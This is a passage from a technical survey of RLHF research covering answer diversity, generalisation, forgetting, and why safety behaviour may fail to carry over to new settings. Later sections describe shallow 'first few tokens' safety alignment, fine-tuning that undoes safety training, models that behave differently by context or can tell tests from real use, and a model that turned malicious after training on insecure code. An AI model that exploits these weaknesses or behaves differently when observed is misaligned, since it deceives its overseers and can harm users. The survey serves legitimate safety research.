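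Multiplying the two scores gives no reward to an answer with a quality of zero, however unusual it is. But an answer with a quality of 0.6 and a diversity of 0.8 gets 0.48, while an answer with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.2 gets only 0.18. A harmful but unusual answer would benefit in the same way if the reward model underrated its harm.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a bonus for individual tokens. As the model writes, a small network predicts the internal representation of the text after the next token. A large prediction error means the text is unfamiliar, and the model gets a bonus unless the token was its most likely choice. The bonus for familiar text shrinks as the network learns, so the model has to keep trying new wording to get it.

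Sun and colleagues tested four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts. For every model, ordinary RLHF made the summaries less varied than SFT had, as in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. The curiosity bonus recovered 8 to 51 per cent of the lost variety in wording, but only 6 to 18 per cent of the lost variety in meaning. This fits the design, because a bonus for unexpected tokens rewards new phrasing even if the content stays the same.

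The quality scores for the summaries were equal or slightly higher, but they came from the same reward model used in training, so they can't be used to detect over-optimisation. In a separate conversation test judged by GPT-4, training with the curiosity bonus also gave better results.

### Training one model in several roles

DARLING makes a model more varied on every prompt, which is little use to someone who asks for Einstein's date of birth. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that lets users switch the variety on and off. MoDA, short for mode-conditioned diversity alignment, trains a single model under six short system prompts, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The numbers have no meaning at first. For each training prompt, every role writes an answer, and the answer's reward is

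quality score + diversity bonus, if the answer is good enough − penalties

The diversity bonus depends on an answer's embedding distance to the most similar answer from another role, so one unusual answer can't earn a bonus for the rest. To set the quality threshold, the program scores five answers from the starting model, takes the lowest score and adds a fraction of the gap between the highest score and the average. The penalties discourage answers that are too long, are in the wrong language or mention the role number. After training, the model gives one ordinary answer when a user leaves out the role and a varied set when a program runs all six roles.

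On open-ended prompts outside the training set, MoDA raised the average embedding distance between Qwen3 8B's answers from 0.13 to 0.48. DivPO, an older method that applies DPO to pairs of rare good answers and common poor ones, reached 0.27. In 100 answers to the prompt "Name a shade of blue", the original model gave 18 different shades and the MoDA model gave 40. Adding the numbered roles to the original model's prompt had much less effect. Rewarding only diversity produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the roles were in use.

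With MoDA, average accuracy on seven standard tests, measured without roles, rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent. Two of the tests, TruthfulQA and a multiple-choice test of common sense, account for more than four-fifths of this gain, while scores for mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions changed by about two points or less. When Qwen3 reasoned before answering, the average rose only from 75.8 to 76.8 per cent. These results are stronger evidence that MoDA preserves general ability than that it improves it.

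With reasoning, quality also fell as variety rose. The embedding distance increased from 0.14 to 0.91, while the quality score on NoveltyBench dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. Even without reasoning, the method barely changed the variety of proposed research papers, and their quality fell slightly. One of the paper's examples shows what a weak quality check can miss. The prompt was for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles gave six different titles, including *The Great Gatsby* but also *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus* and *The Night Tiger*, which are less obvious candidates for such a list.

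*Forty Shades of Blue* warns that the method could produce more varied but misleading or unsafe answers, especially in medicine and law, and suggests combining the roles with verification or other safeguards. For now, users can leave the roles out when they want a single reliable answer. It is still unclear how the six roles would respond to a harmful request. If five refuse and the sixth complies, the sixth answer will differ most from the rest, and only the reward model's score can keep it from receiving the diversity bonus.

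### Keeping the variety of pretraining

The methods above add variety back during RL, while Springer and colleagues try to preserve it during SFT. They had suggested that larger models lose more variety because they fit the post-training examples more closely. Further experiments support this explanation. Models with a lower loss on such examples wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples of the same kind reduced variety further.

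They divide the choice of an answer into two steps. The model first settles what the answer will be about, z, and then writes the text y:

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

Here the sum runs over all possible subjects z. SFT changes both parts. It teaches the model how to answer well, which is part Q, but it also copies the narrow range of subjects in the examples into R. Annotation-anchored training aims to change only Q, in three steps:

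1. During pretraining, each passage of text comes after a short list of tags for its topic, people, places and so on. The model learns to predict the tags as well as the text.
2. During SFT, the example answers have tags too, but the program leaves the tags out of the loss. The model learns to write an answer that suits the tags, without learning which tags the examples favour.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the model first writes its own tags and then an answer to match. The user sees only the answer.

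Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters. For the largest, the entropy of the labels describing its stories was 8.56 in the ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 after annotation-anchored training, which therefore avoided about 85 per cent of the loss caused by ordinary SFT. At the same judged quality, the stories were much more varied than after ordinary SFT. Average accuracy on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge was almost the same as after ordinary SFT, at 62.3 and 62.4 per cent.

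A more controlled experiment used about 200,000 short stories whose topics came from a list of 5, 14 or 48. After ordinary SFT, the model's stories were more varied when the list was longer. This effect was much weaker after annotation-anchored training.

The method's main drawback is that a developer can't apply it to an existing model. When Springer and colleagues added tags only during SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model reached an entropy of 7.06, against 7.67 with the full method and 6.64 with ordinary SFT. Pretraining a large model again is very expensive, and nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of current commercial models. The experiments also stopped at SFT, so a later round of RLHF could still narrow the answers.

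If a model gives bad advice on a harmless subject, better examples can correct it through Q. But if the subject itself is harmful, such as an offensive theme for a joke, the method is designed to preserve the probability that pretraining gave it. A developer could filter R by deleting unwanted tags before the model writes its answer, but Springer and colleagues did not test this.

### Setting the mix of views

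A developer may care less about variety in general than about which views appear and how often. Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify this directly. For prompts on which reasonable people disagree, the developer chooses a target mix q, such as half of the answers for each side, and training maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the mix of views in the model's answers and λ is the weight of the new penalty. Dierking and colleagues prove that the best mix is

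p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) q(s)^α, where α = λ / (β + λ)

for each view s. Here p_RLHF is the mix that ordinary RLHF would aim for. If that mix is 99 to 1 and the target is half and half, then setting λ equal to β gives a mix of 91 to 9, and setting it to nine times β gives 61 to 39. Answers that express the same view keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them, so the penalty changes how often a view appears but not how well the model expresses it.

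Lowering β no longer eliminates the less rewarded view. As β approaches zero with λ fixed, the odds of the more rewarded view over the other approach their odds in the target mix multiplied by e^(Δ/λ), where Δ is the gap between the two views' best rewards. If the target mix is even, Δ is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, the less rewarded view still appears in 12 per cent of answers. A much larger gap or a much smaller λ could still make it very rare.

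In practice, one language model decides which prompts call for a mix of views, and another places each answer on a scale between two opposing sides. Measuring the mix separately for every prompt would take too many samples, so the program pools the ratings across all relevant prompts. This version, called stance-distribution matching, can meet its target even if the model always gives the same answer to a particular question, as long as it takes different sides on different questions. Dierking and colleagues consider this the more natural aim because users seldom ask the same question repeatedly, but two people who ask the same question may still get the same view.

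The method has been tested only in a preliminary experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In two settings, training rewarded one side of a cultural dimension and set a target mix of views on another. The model moved towards the rewarded side of the first and closer to the target mix on the second. Because the reward was for a cultural value rather than for avoiding harm, the experiment doesn't show whether a model can follow a target mix of views and still refuse harmful requests.

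## Answer quality on inputs unlike the training data

Users often send a model prompts unlike its training data. Kirk and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of how well models trained with SFT and RLHF answer such prompts.

### From forum posts to news, and from one instruction to several

"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" compares three systems built on Llama 7B: an SFT model, an RLHF model and best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks from 16 SFT answers. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and a system's score was the share of comparisons it won. The generalisation gap is the score on familiar inputs minus the score on new ones. If the SFT model's score falls from 40 to 20 per cent and the RLHF model's from 50 to 30, the RLHF model gives better answers on both kinds of input, but both models have a gap of 20 points.

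The summarisation results resembled this example. On both Reddit posts and news articles, best-of-16 beat RLHF and RLHF beat SFT, and all three did worse on news by a similar amount. The reward model was only slightly less accurate on news. It picked the summary that people preferred 71.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for Reddit posts, and human raters also agree less with one another on news. Kirk and colleagues infer that best-of-16 did worse on news because the SFT model generated worse summaries to choose from.

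The RLHF model's lead over the SFT model on news summaries depends on GPT-4's judgement. In a check with 25 inputs per test set, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference for 24 per cent of articles and the SFT model's for 8 per cent, a difference of four articles. Human labellers preferred each model's summaries to the reference 30 per cent of the time. The check is too small to show that the models were equally good, but its human judgements do not support the RLHF model's lead.

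For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used Llama 7B models from AlpacaFarm, an earlier research project. One new test set, AlpacaEval, mixed instructions from several public collections. The other, Sequential Instructions, put several steps in each prompt, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. RLHF scored highest on every test set. On AlpacaEval, the gap was about the same for all three systems, though RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT rose by about 3.5 points. RLHF's gap was clearly smaller only on Sequential Instructions.

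In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) later tested the same shift from Reddit to news with newer models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B on Reddit data and had GPT-5-nano compare the models' news summaries with human ones. Llama won 36 per cent of comparisons after SFT and 59 per cent after RLHF with GRPO. Olmo won 39 and 43 per cent, so the advantage of RLHF varied greatly between the two base models.

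Examples from the new domain helped Llama more than RLHF did. After training to imitate a larger model's summaries of news articles, Llama won 83 per cent of comparisons. Some of that gain may reflect the judge's bias toward text written by another model. Karouzos and colleagues also found that training on such synthetic data caused mode collapse.

### Less variety, even with a larger β

Kirk and colleagues measured diversity among 16 summaries of one post and among single summaries of 500 different posts. RLHF sharply reduced the variety of words and content for a single post. The loss across posts was small, and it didn't occur with best-of-16, so the reward model alone can't have caused it. The contradiction score showed no meaningful difference in either comparison.

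They also repeated the experiment with five OPT models. In the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, the average embedding distance for a single post was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF. Across posts, it was 0.73 for both.

These results cover only summarisation. In early tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect the measures suit short texts better, and RLHF models also write longer answers, which distorts the comparison.

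Kirk and colleagues also tried β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, and found that a larger β generally lowered quality and also lowered the diversity of answers to a single post. A stronger penalty would be expected to lower quality, but the loss of diversity is unexpected, because as β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every answer and the target distribution approaches the SFT model.

The objective also limits how far a successful training run can move the model from the SFT model. If training raises the average reward by 2 points, the trained model scores higher than the SFT model on the objective only if β times its KL divergence is less than 2. At β = 1, the divergence must be below 2 nats, enough for a filter to discard 86 per cent of the SFT model's summaries. At β = 0.01, the limit is 200 nats, enough to discard almost all of them. The larger β therefore leaves the model far less room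 to narrow its answers.

The cause probably lies in the training procedure. Kirk and colleagues froze 80 per cent of the network's layers to save computing power, which may have left the model unable to reach the target. They also stopped PPO early, once it seemed to have converged. In addition, PPO estimates the penalty from samples, so a larger β also multiplies the random errors in that estimate. Kirk and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

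### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed the rules of two tasks after training. In a card game, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B had to combine four card values arithmetically to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Each task had one version in text and one with images. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) started from the same SFT checkpoint and used equal computing power. The table gives the success rate under the new rules, in per cent; for navigation, this is the share of correct steps.

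| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

In these comparisons, SFT lowered performance more than RL raised it, and RL's gains were especially small in the card game. RL training also used a checker that gave the model feedback on its errors after each attempt. With ten checking rounds, RL improved performance on the card game under new rules by 6 points, compared with 0.5 points with one round. Without any SFT beforehand, every RL run failed because the base model gave rambling answers that the checker couldn't score. After too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rules.

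These rewards came from an automatic check, so the experiment concerns RLVR, not RLHF. The experiment also used narrow training data for SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of SFT's failure to unchanging training prompts, which let a model ignore the stated rules. It reports that combining varied prompts with worked reasoning in the example answers made SFT match or surpass RL on its tests, including on puzzles larger than any in training.

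Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons also gave SFT too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, such as science and planning. RL raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem matched RL in mathematics but scored lower on the other tasks, though RL had learned from eight attempts per problem. When SFT received as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, it came close to RL on the other tasks. Adding 98,000 failed attempts, which may contain sound intermediate steps, raised SFT's average there to match RL's.

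The source of the solutions also mattered. The best SFT model outperformed RL after training on a mixture of solutions, 90 per cent from the RL-trained model and 10 per cent from a larger model. This is good evidence that SFT can generalise, but a developer who uses this method has to run RL first. Hou and colleagues also found that larger datasets covered more rare solution methods, and that the trained models used these methods to solve more of the unfamiliar questions. Variety in the training examples may therefore help a model handle new tasks as well as give varied answers.

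Formatting probably affected some of the scores. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2 per cent, the RL model scored 45.7 per cent, and an SFT model trained on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1 per cent. Random guessing would score higher than 1.1 per cent, so the test program probably failed to find an answer in much of that model's output.

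The dispute continues. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, treats RL's advantage as real and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. Both sides thus attribute at least part of the difference to the examples a model learns from.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Training on one task can also make a model worse at tasks it could already do, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with either reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The RL runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They ran dozens of versions of each method and tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. When the two methods did similarly well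 on the new task, RL models kept nearly all of their earlier ability, while SFT models lost a substantial part, most of all after training on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues used KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on prompts from the new task, to predict how much a model forgets. π₀ is the model before training on that task and π is the model after it. To test the idea with little compute, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions were fully correct. The KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting for the language models.

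The digit task shows why RL can stay closer to the starting model than SFT. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the network answers 4 with probability 0.6, 6 with 0.1 and 9 with 0.3. RL tends to remove the wrong answer, 9, and keep the ratio of the right ones, as the perfect filter does. The probabilities become 0.86 for 4 and 0.14 for 6, which is 0.36 nats from the starting model. An SFT dataset that labels every such image "6" also teaches the network to be right every time, but the result is 2.3 nats from the starting model.

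Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the distribution closest to the starting model's among those that always pass. They measure closeness by KL(π ‖ π₀). The best predictor of forgetting was the opposite divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), but KL(π ‖ π₀) did almost as well in the digit task (93 per cent).

Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns rather than the algorithm used to train it. SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the labels were chosen to minimise the divergence, and it matched RL when the labels were answers from an RL-trained model. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a model only on its own correct answers, and it forgot about as little as with ordinary RL. A method that used wrong answers written by another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT. These results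 count against another group's claim that RL's advantage comes from learning from wrong answers.

Later work supports the advantage of RL more firmly than the use of KL divergence to predict forgetting.

- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO forgot less than SFT and moved less far. The correlation between distance and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger distance did not always mean more forgetting.
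- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with just six data points per model and test.
- *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no link under GRPO. With evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the weights, greater distance did go with lower accuracy on the earlier task.

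Penalizing a model for drifting from its earlier behavior on a new task cannot guarantee that it keeps its old abilities. A model trained on chemistry, for example, can behave almost as before on chemistry prompts but quite differently on prompts left out of training. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on the old task bounds the loss of reward there, but computing this divergence requires data from the old task. A penalty computed on the new task prevents forgetting only if the data from the two tasks are similar enough.

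Developers can help a model keep its old behaviour by mixing old examples into the new training data, a method known as replay. According to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new data alone in theory reduces the probability of the old behaviour to zero, while SFT on a dataset with 10 per cent old examples leaves it at 10 per cent. The paper's version of RL keeps the old behaviour, but its target distribution already includes that behaviour.

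SFT can also use a KL penalty. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined this penalty with approximate replay. At β = 0.001, the model learned the new task as well as with ordinary SFT and forgot less than a seventh as much. At β = 0.01, it forgot almost nothing but learned the new task slightly less well.

### What a theoretical guarantee assumes

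Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that a model trained on n prompts comes close to the best achievable value of the RLHF objective on new prompts. The remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many prompts halve it. The proof assumes that the training and test prompts come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the true reward is available during training, so there is no reward model to exploit, and that this reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer:

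r(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y)

The vector φ lists the features and θ* their true weights. With β set to 1, the gradient that training follows is

V(θ* − θ)

where θ holds the model's current weights for the features. V is a matrix that records how much the features vary among the model's answers to each training prompt, averaged over those prompts. If a feature never varies there, V contains nothing about it and training never corrects its weight.

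The proof therefore needs a coverage condition. For every possible prompt and answer, the part of φ outside the directions covered by V must be tiny and shrink at least as fast as 1/n. Suppose one feature records whether an answer deletes a user's files. No answer does this in ordinary chat, so the feature is always zero, and collecting more chats won't change that. If the model later gains access to a file system, this feature is entirely uncovered. The condition then fails, and the theorem gives no guarantee about deleted files. An unfamiliar language or tool poses the same problem if it involves features absent from the training data.

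Li and colleagues tested the predicted rate in small simulations with 24 and 32 features, not on language models. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound in safety-critical settings, where real preferences may not fit a weighted sum, could underestimate alignment errors.

### Competence and safety can generalise differently

A model that follows multi-step instructions well may also follow harmful ones well. The win rates and accuracy scores above measure skill, and a model can apply its skills to a new subject but fail to refuse harmful requests about it. If that happens, better generalisation makes its harmful answers more useful.

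In a separate test of safety, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on preferences about cybercrime requests and tested them on requests about violence and physical harm, using OpenAI's moderation tool to flag unsafe answers. RLHF with GRPO raised the share of Olmo's answers that passed from 36 to 46 per cent on cybercrime, but the share barely changed on violence, from 48 to 47 per cent. KTO, a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad, raised the share to 66 per cent on cybercrime and 62 per cent on violence. The gain from KTO thus carried over to a new kind of harm and the gain from GRPO did not, even though the requests were still single prompts that called for a written answer.

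## Why safety behaviour can depend on the conditions of training

A gain in safety may not carry over to a new kind of harm, because the training objective measures a model's behaviour only on the training prompts.

### Equal scores on the training prompts

In RLHF, the reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the training prompts. Two models that behave alike on these prompts therefore get the same score, even if they behave differently on other prompts.

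Suppose a developer trains a model only on chat prompts, and users later connect it to tools. The reference model refuses 20 per cent of harmful requests in both settings. Refusing earns a reward of 1, complying earns 0, and β is 0.1. A consistent policy refuses every harmful request in both settings. A chat-only policy refuses every harmful request in chat but behaves like the reference model when it has tools. In chat, both policies earn a reward of 1 and are −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats from the reference model, so both score 1 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.839.

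| Policy | Refusals in chat | Refusals with tools | Score on chat prompts alone | Score if 1% of prompts involve tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 100% | 100% | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| Chat-only | 100% | 20% | 0.839 | 0.833 |

A better reward model or a longer run could not separate the two policies, since both already score almost as high as possible. A policy that never refused a request involving tools would also score 0.839, so the KL penalty doesn't keep the model near its old behaviour in the new setting. Adding a few tool prompts makes the scores differ, but only by 0.006.

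The policy that chat training produces depends on the network. If a program stored a separate list of probabilities for every prompt, training it on chat would leave the lists for tool prompts unchanged, so it would learn to refuse only in chat. A language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to refuse in chat also changes its answers elsewhere, in ways the training objective doesn't specify.

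### Models built to behave differently by context

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which training on one context ruins behaviour in another. They treat a model as a mixture of N policies, each of which specifies what to do in every context:

π(y | x) = w₁ π₁(y | x) + … + w_N π_N(y | x)

The weights w add up to 1. If RL changes only these weights, they follow the equation Sinha and colleagues derived for the probabilities of single outcomes, except that each policy's average reward on the training prompts replaces the outcome's reward. The weights of policies with less than the highest average reward shrink towards zero. Among equally rewarded policies, those that start with more weight gain weight relative to the others. A policy's behaviour on other prompts has no effect on its weight.

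In their simplest experiment, the researchers put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each multiple-choice question. They used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, two policies. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and declines those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Each response begins with the name of the policy that produced it. After SFT, the model used each name about half the time.

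The researchers then applied RL to questions labelled A and rewarded only correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on those labelled B. RL on questions labelled B had the opposite effect. Both sets contained the same questions, so the model was still able to answer the ones it declined.

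If Alice's share doubles, accuracy on questions labelled A should double too. Barzdukas and colleagues explain that they had measured accuracy at a temperature of zero, which exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mixture. In preliminary runs at a temperature of 1, accuracy did double, from 30 to 60 per cent.

The chat-only policy in the tool example kept its old behaviour with tools, but here training on one context made behaviour in the other worse, because a single choice between Alice and Bob controlled both. The effect also appeared in larger models, up to Gemma 3 27B, and when two different question collections replaced the labels. It was slightly weaker when the policies differed in the language of their reasoning instead of in their names.

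Another experiment used years as labels for three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and declined later ones. SFT gave them shares of roughly 80, 15 and 5 per cent respectively. RL on questions from 2025 raised the 2025 policy to 81 per cent, although the 2026 policy answers those questions equally well. This fits the prediction that the more common of two equally rewarded policies gains on the other. RL on questions from 2026 then raised the 2026 policy to 96 per cent. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, but the researchers had built no policy that answered them, so RL had no such policy to select.

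These experiments prove that a model can succeed in training and fail completely elsewhere, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary models. The researchers trained the model to behave differently in different contexts, labelled those contexts explicitly and made its outputs identify the policy it was following. They relaxed these conditions one at a time but found it hard to relax them all together. The model also failed by refusing to answer harmless questions, not by behaving harmfully. The labels do have a realistic counterpart, since leading models can often distinguish a test from real use.

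### Safety in the first few tokens

An unfinished answer is a context too, because a model conditions each token on the ones before it. Training can therefore cover the openings of harmful answers and miss what follows. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in the Llama 2 and Gemma models of the time. They collected harmful answers to 330 requests and, at each position k, compared the safety-trained model with its base model:

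KL( π_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

Changing only how a model begins its answers can be enough to make harmful answers rare. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.8 and completes it with probability 0.9 once it has started, so the probability of the full answer is 0.72. Reducing the probability of starting to 0.001 reduces the probability of the full answer to 0.0009, even though the probability of completing an answer once started is still 0.9.

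A model also tends to keep refusing once its response begins as a refusal. When Qi and colleagues started the response with the first few words of a refusal, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to between 2 and 16 per cent of the requests, compared with 69 per cent without those words. The model had learned from ordinary text that help seldom follows a refusal.

Qi and colleagues explain why standard training goes no further than this. In SFT, people don't write example answers that begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, the reward model scores only answers that the model itself produces. If the model starts a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a run with 20,000 harmful prompts will produce about two such starts, far too few to teach it how to recover.

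Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. When training raises the probability p of a token, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p. The first token of a refusal may be unlikely under the base model, so its gradient is large. Later tokens are already likely once the refusal has begun, so their gradients are smaller. The proof assumes that these later probabilities approach 1, but Lyu and colleagues measured an average of only around 0.5 in two Llama models. The gradients on later tokens are still considerable at that level, so the theorem explains why training affects the opening more strongly but not why it would leave the rest unchanged.

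If safety training mostly affects the opening, a model that gets past it without refusing may continue much as its base model would. Qi and colleagues therefore proposed training on recovery examples. Each one consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. Training minimises

−ln π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)

Each training example contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. In half of the examples k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. No person would write such text, but it covers situations that standard training misses. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless requests and the model's own earlier answers to them. The trained model diverged more from the base model at later positions in its answers. When an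 answer had already started badly, the model continued harmfully in under 5 per cent of tests, down from 42 to 57 per cent before the training. Its win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

### Depth in newer models

Newer research suggests that how far into an answer safety training reaches depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. At token positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version that trains in stages. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety. Their divergence from the base model stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts but low on general prompts.

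*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow. Its method has a model assess a conversation before deciding how to respond. The difference between the model's versions with and without safety training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The method therefore moves the effect of training to a more useful place but does not extend it to the whole output.

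A high divergence late in an answer doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a change of style would also raise it. But comparisons of behaviour also link reasoning to safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models, and the three safest were reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. These three differ from the others in many other ways, so reasoning may not be why they were safer.

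Models may also detect harm in an answer without refusing to continue it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that open an assistant's turn at various points in an answer and examined the network's activations at those markers. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from a harmless one. Activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. Information that could support a refusal was therefore present late in the answer, but it was tied to the turn format used to train the model as an assistant.

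### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. They define a model as elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than its alignment training did, brings it back close to its original behaviour.

The argument starts from data compression. A program can use a model to store a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives the text, so a model that predicts its data well also compresses them well. Ji and colleagues treat training as a search for the shortest code for all the data combined. Pretraining data vastly outnumber alignment data, so they account for most of the total length. When the model has to use some of its limited capacity to fit new data, a worse fit to the alignment data therefore lengthens the code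 much less than a worse fit to the pretraining data.

Under their assumptions, a small amount of new data worsens the fit to each dataset roughly in inverse proportion to its size:

change for alignment data ≈ k × change for pretraining data, where k = size of pretraining data / size of alignment data

If k is 1,000 and further training worsens the fit to the pretraining data by 0.001 nats per token, the fit to the alignment data worsens by about 1 nat per token. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

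The theorem assumes that the model learns all the data together, whereas developers train on one dataset after another. Under this assumption, a model would follow the alignment data in only about 1 in 1,000 cases where the two datasets conflict. Finished assistants almost always follow it, so the order and format of training must matter as well as the amount of data. Ji and colleagues name a different assumption, about how probability is distributed within each dataset, as their main theoretical limitation.

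They also ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they saved copies of a model at several points during SFT, then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training on earlier copies' answers produced a lower loss in every comparison, though the gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable text, that alone would lower the loss, without any pull towards pretraining.

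In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models first trained on more positive reviews or safe answers started with higher scores but fell faster and ended lower. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But training on unsafe answers pushes a model towards unsafe answers, which isn't the same as returning it to the mixture of texts it learned in pretraining. A rapid fall therefore shows that the safety training was fragile, but is weaker evidence that the model is returning to its pretrained behaviour.

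### A character that carries over

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah give a reason to expect safety behaviour to carry over to new settings. To predict stories, speeches and forum threads, a base model must learn to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters. In their view, post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Users then mostly interact with that character, and its traits affect how it behaves in settings that training never covered.

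On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. If the Assistant gives answer y to prompt x, characters likely to give that answer become more probable and others less so. By Bayes' rule, the result in the earlier tool example then depends on what the model learned in pretraining as well as on which situations the training examples cover. Suppose pretraining has made characters who refuse harmful requests everywhere 200 times as probable as characters who refuse them only in chat. Chat examples fit both equally well, so the ratio stays at 200 to 1, and the model almost always follows the consistent policy. Barzdukas and colleagues made their two policies equally common before RL began, so their results don't show how common such split policies are in an ordinary base model.

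Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, it also expressed a desire to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Their explanation is that inserting security flaws suggests a malicious character unless someone asked for them, in which case it suggests an obedient one. Research on GPT-4o's internals supports this, finding that a feature that strongly controlled the broad misbehaviour also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

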